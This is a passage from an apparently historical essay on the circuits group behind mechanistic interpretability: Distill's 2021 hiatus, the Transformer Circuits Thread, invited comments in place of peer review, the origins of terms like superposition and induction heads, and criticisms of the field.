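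Outsiders who were not authors also contributed through conversation. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for challenging them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, which plot one neuron's response as a stimulus changes, and pressing them on the importance of families of neurons. They say this made their work much stronger, and the study of ten curve detectors as one family shows his influence. Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry introduced Cammarata to the idea of recurring patterns in biological circuits. Tom McGrath of DeepMind suggested the comparison with Thomas Kuhn's work.

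### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that might be extended indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata drafted the announcement with two colleagues, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They were explaining their own decision, and they were unusually frank about what had gone wrong.

They had lost faith in the original idea. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones weren't persuaded by its publication in a journal. They also concluded that the obstacle to making such articles was the enormous effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills each one took, rather than a lack of journals.

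The editors did much of that work. With some early articles, they spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams, the writing and the explanation, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. Their help often came too late, because the authors had already settled the basic structure. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews slowed down.

The editors also had conflicting jobs, because they mentored authors whose work they might later have to reject. Sometimes they contributed so much that the authors offered them co-authorship, which would have rewarded them fairly but prevented them from judging the article independently.

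Articles by Distill's own editors caused a similar problem. Few people had the skills and the interest to write for Distill, so editors wrote a sizeable share of what it published. Critics saw this as a way for editors to promote themselves. In response, Distill declined to publish several articles by editors that it thought readers would value. In 2018 the editors expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as their team grew, but by 2021 these were one of their reasons for stopping.

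The editors defended these articles as one of the best things about the journal and guessed that for each critic there were many satisfied readers who said nothing. They had an obvious interest in believing this, and the guess is hard to check. The complaint about workload is more convincing, partly because they admitted that their own reviewing no longer met their standards.

The editors thought most researchers should publish on their own websites rather than in journals. They agreed that formal review can catch errors, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback and make research groups answer outside criticism, but they doubted that journals were the best way to do this. In their view, most papers interest only a handful of specialists, the same people a journal would ask to review them. They had also seen reviewers work far harder on open discussions of papers they cared about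 than on routine reviews.

### A website of their own

Five months later, Anthropic opened the Transformer Circuits Thread with the framework, a set of exercises, some rough video talks, PySvelte and the description of Garcon. The team explained on the thread's home page that it would previously have submitted such work to the journal Distill. Because Distill was on hiatus, the team followed the example of researcher David Ha, who had published projects on custom websites.

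The team kept several of Distill's practices on the new site. They invited outside researchers to comment on some articles and published the comments underneath, sometimes with a reply. Olah used the same space to summarise later research on the framework and to correct the diagram affected by the library bug. The original and corrected versions appear together.

The team could also publish more quickly. Something new appeared on the site every month from January to October 2024, often a collection of short notes on unfinished work. In the April 2025 and May 2026 editions of *Circuits Updates*, the team asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The notes give other researchers early access to ideas and small results that might never have become papers. But people may still cite them as finished findings, especially when the notes come from a well-known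 company.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison praised two of Anthropic's 2025 papers for appearing as interactive web pages instead of PDFs. Nanda thought that papers in the field tended to be well written, but that their many technical terms were scattered and no paper introduced the whole subject. He wrote his glossary partly to fix this.

The interactive format can also make it harder to hide bad results. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues published a page for every feature in 90 trained dictionaries, showing the text that activates the feature and its effect on the model's predictions. Readers can pick features at random and judge how many make sense, so they can check more than they could in most journals.

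Publishing this way still takes a lot of work, but a company now pays for it. Colleagues at Anthropic tested drafts of the framework for clarity, Olah drew the illustrations, and Ben Mann built a secure way to share visualizations. Chen and Carter built the interface for the 2023 features. An independent researcher can use Distill's page template for free but doesn't have a staff like this. The research is also slow because the researchers want to explain so much. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding the algorithms a system uses to turn inputs into outputs.

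### Comments in place of reviewers

The invited comments served some of the purposes of peer review, sometimes better than peer review itself does. Several commenters on *Toy Models* repeated experiments, which reviewers seldom do, and McGrath found a solution that the authors had missed.

In his comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Nanda described training an autoencoder on a public one-layer model and finding that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. However, more than half the features belonged to a cluster that almost never fired, and nearly all of these detected the same direction in the activations. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar cluster and thought their training method had caused it. Nanda found the same direction when he trained from different random starts, and took this as a sign that it was a real property of the model. The article includes both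 interpretations, so readers can see that the question was open.

The authors chose the commenters from people with whom they had already discussed early results. McGrath had also helped with *Zoom In* and given support and comments on the framework. Nanda, a former member of the team, had co-authored the framework. People this close to the work understand it well and can respond quickly, but they are less likely to question the whole approach, and they cannot block publication.

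The authors had already gained much of this control at Distill, where earlier contributors to the circuits thread decided which articles joined it. But Distill had uninvolved editors to handle disagreements. On the company's site, team members edit one another's notes, and outsiders who disagree have to publish elsewhere. They have done so on forums and in their own papers, but a reader of the original article may never find these responses.

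Formal review might not have caught the error in the framework's diagram, since reviewers rarely inspect an author's software. It might have changed *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* more. Outsiders could look for induction heads in public models, but they had no access to the 13-billion-parameter model behind part of the argument, so they couldn't check that part by replication, as they did with *Toy Models*. A journal editor could have asked for the missing ablations, or for a narrower claim, before agreeing to publish.

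## How much of the field's vocabulary came from this group

Publishing on its own website also let the group choose its own terms, since no reviewer from an older field could insist on that field's words. Many researchers have since adopted the group's terms, but this doesn't settle who deserves credit for the concepts. The person who names an idea may not be the one who first had it, or the one who persuaded hundreds of people to work on it.

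The group was fairly candid about which of its ideas were not new. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that others had already suggested versions of their first and third claims, and that the third was also called "convergent learning". Elhage and colleagues wrote at the start of *Toy Models* that superposition "isn't a novel idea".

### Features and circuits

"Feature" was a common word in machine learning long before 2020, and the idea of a concept as a pattern over many neurons is also old. According to the history in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described these distributed representations in 1986, and Hinton showed that networks can learn them. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman found the directions along which a small recurrent network's activations varied most, and used them to track its activations as it processed a sentence.

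Olah and colleagues turned this into a research programme by claiming that directions are the basic units throughout a network and that people can understand them one at a time. Amodei notes that people had at least vaguely wanted to understand networks' computations since networks first existed, but he thinks Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything networks do. Amodei co-founded Anthropic with Olah and isn't a neutral judge, but his claim is modest and consistent with the earlier work.

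David Bau and colleagues were already studying individual neurons in another way. In Network Dissection (2017), they compared the parts of an image where a neuron fired with regions that people had labelled as, say, "dog" or "lamp", and scored the overlap. This method labels a whole layer automatically and produces scores that others can compare, while the circuits team spent months on ten neurons. But it can only find concepts that people have labelled, so it would have missed high-low frequency detectors. Bau and colleagues also rotated a layer's axes at random and found that far fewer of the new axes matched a labelled concept, which is early evidence for what the circuits team later called a privileged basis.

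Work on circuits has a precedent in the 1990s, when C. Lee Giles and others tried to recover the algorithms that recurrent networks had learned. They extracted finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit in terms of features and weights, but many researchers now use the word more loosely, for any set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces a model's performance on one task. Researchers can find a circuit of this kind without being able to interpret any of its weights.

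Atticus Geiger and colleagues drew on the theory of causation. In their approach, causal abstraction, a researcher starts with a simple algorithm and tests whether the network implements it, whereas the circuits team worked from the weights to the algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network that adds three numbers adds the first two before the third. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activations that should represent 4 + 5 from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network now answers 12, which is 9 + 3. Swapping activations like this later became one of the field's standard tools, under the name activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Geiger's team and one by Jesse Vig's, both from outside the circuits thread.

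### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Linguists call a word with several meanings polysemous, and the earliest work on superposition that Elhage and colleagues knew of was about such words. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. For "bank", this would be

v(bank) ≈ a · v(edge of a river) + b · v(financial institution)

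They then proposed that embeddings in general are sums of a few "atoms of discourse" from a much larger set. Gabriel Goh explored the same idea in other kinds of embedding before he co-wrote *Zoom In*, so the group probably inherited it.

Other researchers were also finding neurons with several unrelated meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2020 paper by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas and a 2021 paper on the language model BERT. The group popularised the name "polysemantic" for such neurons and, more importantly, connected them to superposition.

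The group also took its mathematics from elsewhere, drawing on compressed sensing and on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on in 1996. Neuroscientists usually think of biological neurons as a sparse code for what an animal sees. Elhage and colleagues instead wanted to find sparse features hidden in neurons that aren't sparse.

Neuroscientists had also long discussed distributed codes, but the term covers two different ideas. Four shapes in four colours make sixteen possible items. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item. A code with four neurons for shape and four for colour needs eight. A binary code, which gives each item a different pattern of on and off, needs only four. People have called both smaller codes distributed, but the eight-neuron code represents independent properties separately, while the four-neuron code represents more items than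 it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues called the first property decomposability and the second superposition. The four-neuron code also fails if two items appear at once, which is why the researchers paid so much attention to how often features occur together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* claims credit for showing feature superposition in a neural network, which nobody had done unambiguously before, as far as the team knew. It did so in networks whose true features the team had chosen. Amodei similarly says that the hypothesis already existed for vision models, but that around 2021 the group realised the problem was much worse in language models and would be central to understanding them.

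### Attention heads and the residual stream

In the 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues traced the residual stream back to highway networks and LSTMs, two earlier designs from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. Other papers on transformers usually called the stream's vectors embeddings. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" because "embedding" suggests that a vector describes only the token at its own position, and they thought the stream often carries information about other tokens too.

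The group also wrote that most of its mathematical observations weren't new. Yihe Dong and colleagues had already split an attention network into paths and derived the same structure as the framework's path expansion, but they were studying what such networks can express in general, not what a particular trained head does. Noam Shazeer and colleagues had described multi-head attention in a form close to the framework's tensors. The names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are therefore more clearly the group's own than the algebra is. The group's contribution was to use the algebra to interpret a model's weights.

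The closest precedent for studying attention heads is the research on BERT's internals. By 2019 several teams had matched individual heads to grammatical relations, and Elena Voita and colleagues had shown that some heads mattered causally. Elhage and colleagues pointed readers to a review of this work by Anna Rogers and colleagues, but said they wanted a complete account of the computation rather than a description of attention patterns. The difference matters for induction heads, because attention patterns alone don't reveal that they depend on a previous-token head. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, agree that interpreting pairs of heads went beyond earlier work. The group has a stronger claim to have both found and named the induction head than any other concept here.

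### What "mechanistic" was supposed to mean

Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. In 2020 saliency maps were the main kind of interpretability research in computer vision, and computer vision dominated machine learning. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, papers citing the main vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the main language conferences by more than three to one. The term was useful at the time because reading a network's weights was a different method from highlighting pixels.

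It became less useful in 2021, when the group moved to language models. Researchers there already studied neurons, attention and internal representations. They had run their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference had had an interpretability track since 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the group's methods were new to vision but continued existing work on language. They distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

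- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model;
- any research that looks inside a model;
- research by people from the community that grew up around the circuits work and AI safety;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The third meaning describes people rather than methods. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Some researchers close to Geiger want a definition even stricter than the first, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. The standard account of induction heads wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't explain how the model detects that a text is repeating itself. The community has also readopted some of the gradient-based methods behind saliency maps, so the original contrast has largely disappeared.

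### How far the terms have spread

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. These figures measure the subject's popularity better than the group's influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students look for advisers, funders look for researchers, and charities concerned about AI risk have granted millions of dollars, so researchers have good reasons to apply the term "mechanistic interpretability" to work they would have done anyway.

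Definitions in surveys are more informative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists four core concepts (circuits, features, superposition and the residual stream) and credits all four to papers by Olah or his colleagues. But it uses "polysemantic" for features that consist of several neurons, whereas the term originally described neurons that respond to several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* has 27 authors, including Saphra, and none of them wrote the papers that introduced these terms. They still build their basic chapter on polysemantic neurons, features, the residual stream and circuits. But they define a feature as any "geometric structure" in activation space that predicts and affects how a concept is expressed, so a feature no longer has to be a direction. Shi and colleagues wrote more than 80 pages on superposition alone.

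The group's concepts have also shaped teaching. Popular guides often start their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. The organisers of an ICML 2024 workshop defined the field as reverse engineering, in almost the same words as the 2021 framework. Since 2021 a training programme called MATS has brought many people into interpretability from outside machine learning. In February 2023 Olah reported that induction heads were coming up more often in debates about whether neural networks understand anything, apparently because they are a concrete example of a network carrying out an algorithm.

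Acceptance among academics has been less complete. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic". The same year, Amodei complained about reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for what looked like pretexts. But Bau and Geiger, who lead the parallel approaches, were by then willing to work under the same name. They co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda, who co-wrote the framework, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote *Toy Models*.

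### The charge of renaming old ideas

Around 2023, researchers from the older language community began to complain publicly that newcomers were reinventing their methods. Part of the complaint is clearly right. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two teams had used it in 2020. Language researchers had also published on sparse codes since at least 2018, five years before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

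It's less clear how much of this is the group's fault. The framework and *Toy Models* both have long sections on earlier work, and the team admitted in *Toy Models* that readers had later pointed out further connections, which it didn't understand well enough to review. One of the sharpest complaints, by Yonatan Belinkov, was about a paper on representation engineering rather than circuits. Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote that paper, so people outside Olah's circle were ignoring the same literature.

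Some new names also marked real differences. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described untangling polysemantic neurons as essentially the same problem as "disentangling" representations, which other researchers already studied. By 2022 the group thought the two problems were quite different, because disentanglement research usually looks for a few important factors, such as lighting or rotation, while superposition involves a huge number of rare ones.

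The worst effect of the split was that people repeated old mistakes. By 2019, language researchers knew that probes could appear to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they responded with stricter baselines. Anyone who knew that work would have wanted to compare sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers in 2023 rather than 2025, but a reader whose guide to the field starts in 2021 is unlikely to know about the earlier research.

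### The charge of steering everyone towards one problem

Vocabulary also influences what researchers work on. Once they describe unreadable neurons as features in superposition, the obvious next step is to extract the features. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that work from Anthropic often sets the community's focus, and they cite eleven pieces of follow-up work on sparse autoencoders from 2024 alone. Even in November 2026, the chapter on extracting features is the longest technical chapter of *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

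This would be a good use of effort if the diagnosis were well established, but the researchers who made it never said it was. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they found superposition useful in practice but that it "still isn't that tested", and that multidimensional features seemed quite plausible. Others committed to the idea more firmly.

In the group's defence, the problem it described was real. Several teams had found neurons with unrelated meanings, and anyone who wanted to interpret a language model's weights would have run into them. *Toy Models* also proposed more than one way forward, though most people chose sparse autoencoders because they worked on existing models and gave quick results. But the vocabulary did some harm, because people are less likely to look for other explanations when a name already contains one.

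### The case against working from the bottom up

Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the parts. Meteorologists, for example, study the weather without tracking molecules. Removing entire layers also often changes a model's behaviour very little, which suggests to them that overall organisation matters more than individual components.

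They also argue that a short explanation of a model must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same.

The point about unusual cases is their best, and it fits the trouble that sparse autoencoders had with rare concepts. The rest of the compression argument is weaker, because an explanation doesn't have to fit in anyone's head at once. Nobody can remember the source code of an operating system, but engineers can find a fault in it by looking up the relevant part. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a network divides into parts that people can look up separately, and the comparison with weather doesn't answer that question.

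Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointments from more than a decade of research, including a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, in which months of work produced a partial explanation of one task that held up less well when the format changed slightly. That example is fair, but the list also includes saliency maps, and Olah had coined "mechanistic" to distance his work from them. It also includes the 2021 paper on BERT, which showed that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the choice of text. Wattenberg co-wrote that paper and later *Toy Models*, so the field was finding some of its own errors.

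As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. A researcher finds a pattern of activity that goes with honesty, for example, and strengthens or weakens it. The method doesn't require an account of circuits, but it relies on properties having directions in activation space, so the two sides share at least one basic concept.

Hendrycks and Hiscott end by arguing that the field's track record should determine how much attention it gets, not the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Their essay was partly a reply to Amodei, who had just bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. That deadline is still far off, but DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have since moved away from seeking complete explanations and closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.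 The essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far, given what researchers now know about curve detectors and induction heads.

### What others would have found anyway

Hoagy Cunningham's team and Anthropic's published their sparse autoencoders at about the same time, but this is weak evidence that the method would have appeared without the group. The two teams worked separately on a problem that the group had set for both of them. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote Cunningham's paper, had already written with his colleagues at Conjecture that *Toy Models* inspired their first experiments with the method.

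Work that predates the group's papers, or has no connection to them, is better evidence. Arora and colleagues had the basic idea of superposition in 2016, Dong and colleagues derived the path structure, and Vig's and Geiger's teams swapped activations in 2020. Most of the individual tools would probably have appeared without Olah. Someone else would probably have found induction heads too, though perhaps a few years later. Research on attention heads had concentrated on BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, but induction heads are easiest to notice in models that continue a text. Once such models became common, somebody was likely to give one a repeated sequence and look at what its heads did.

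It's harder to believe that someone else would have combined these pieces to try to explain a whole network from its weights. Dong and colleagues had the algebra but used it for something else, and Arora and colleagues had sparse features but studied word embeddings. Many people entered the field because of arguments about AI risk, and they might not have come without this group. Saphra and Wiegreffe, despite their criticism, credit this community with making interpretability popular. Without it, the language researchers who already had a workshop and a conference track would still have studied transformers, probably with fewer people and less money, but with better baselines.
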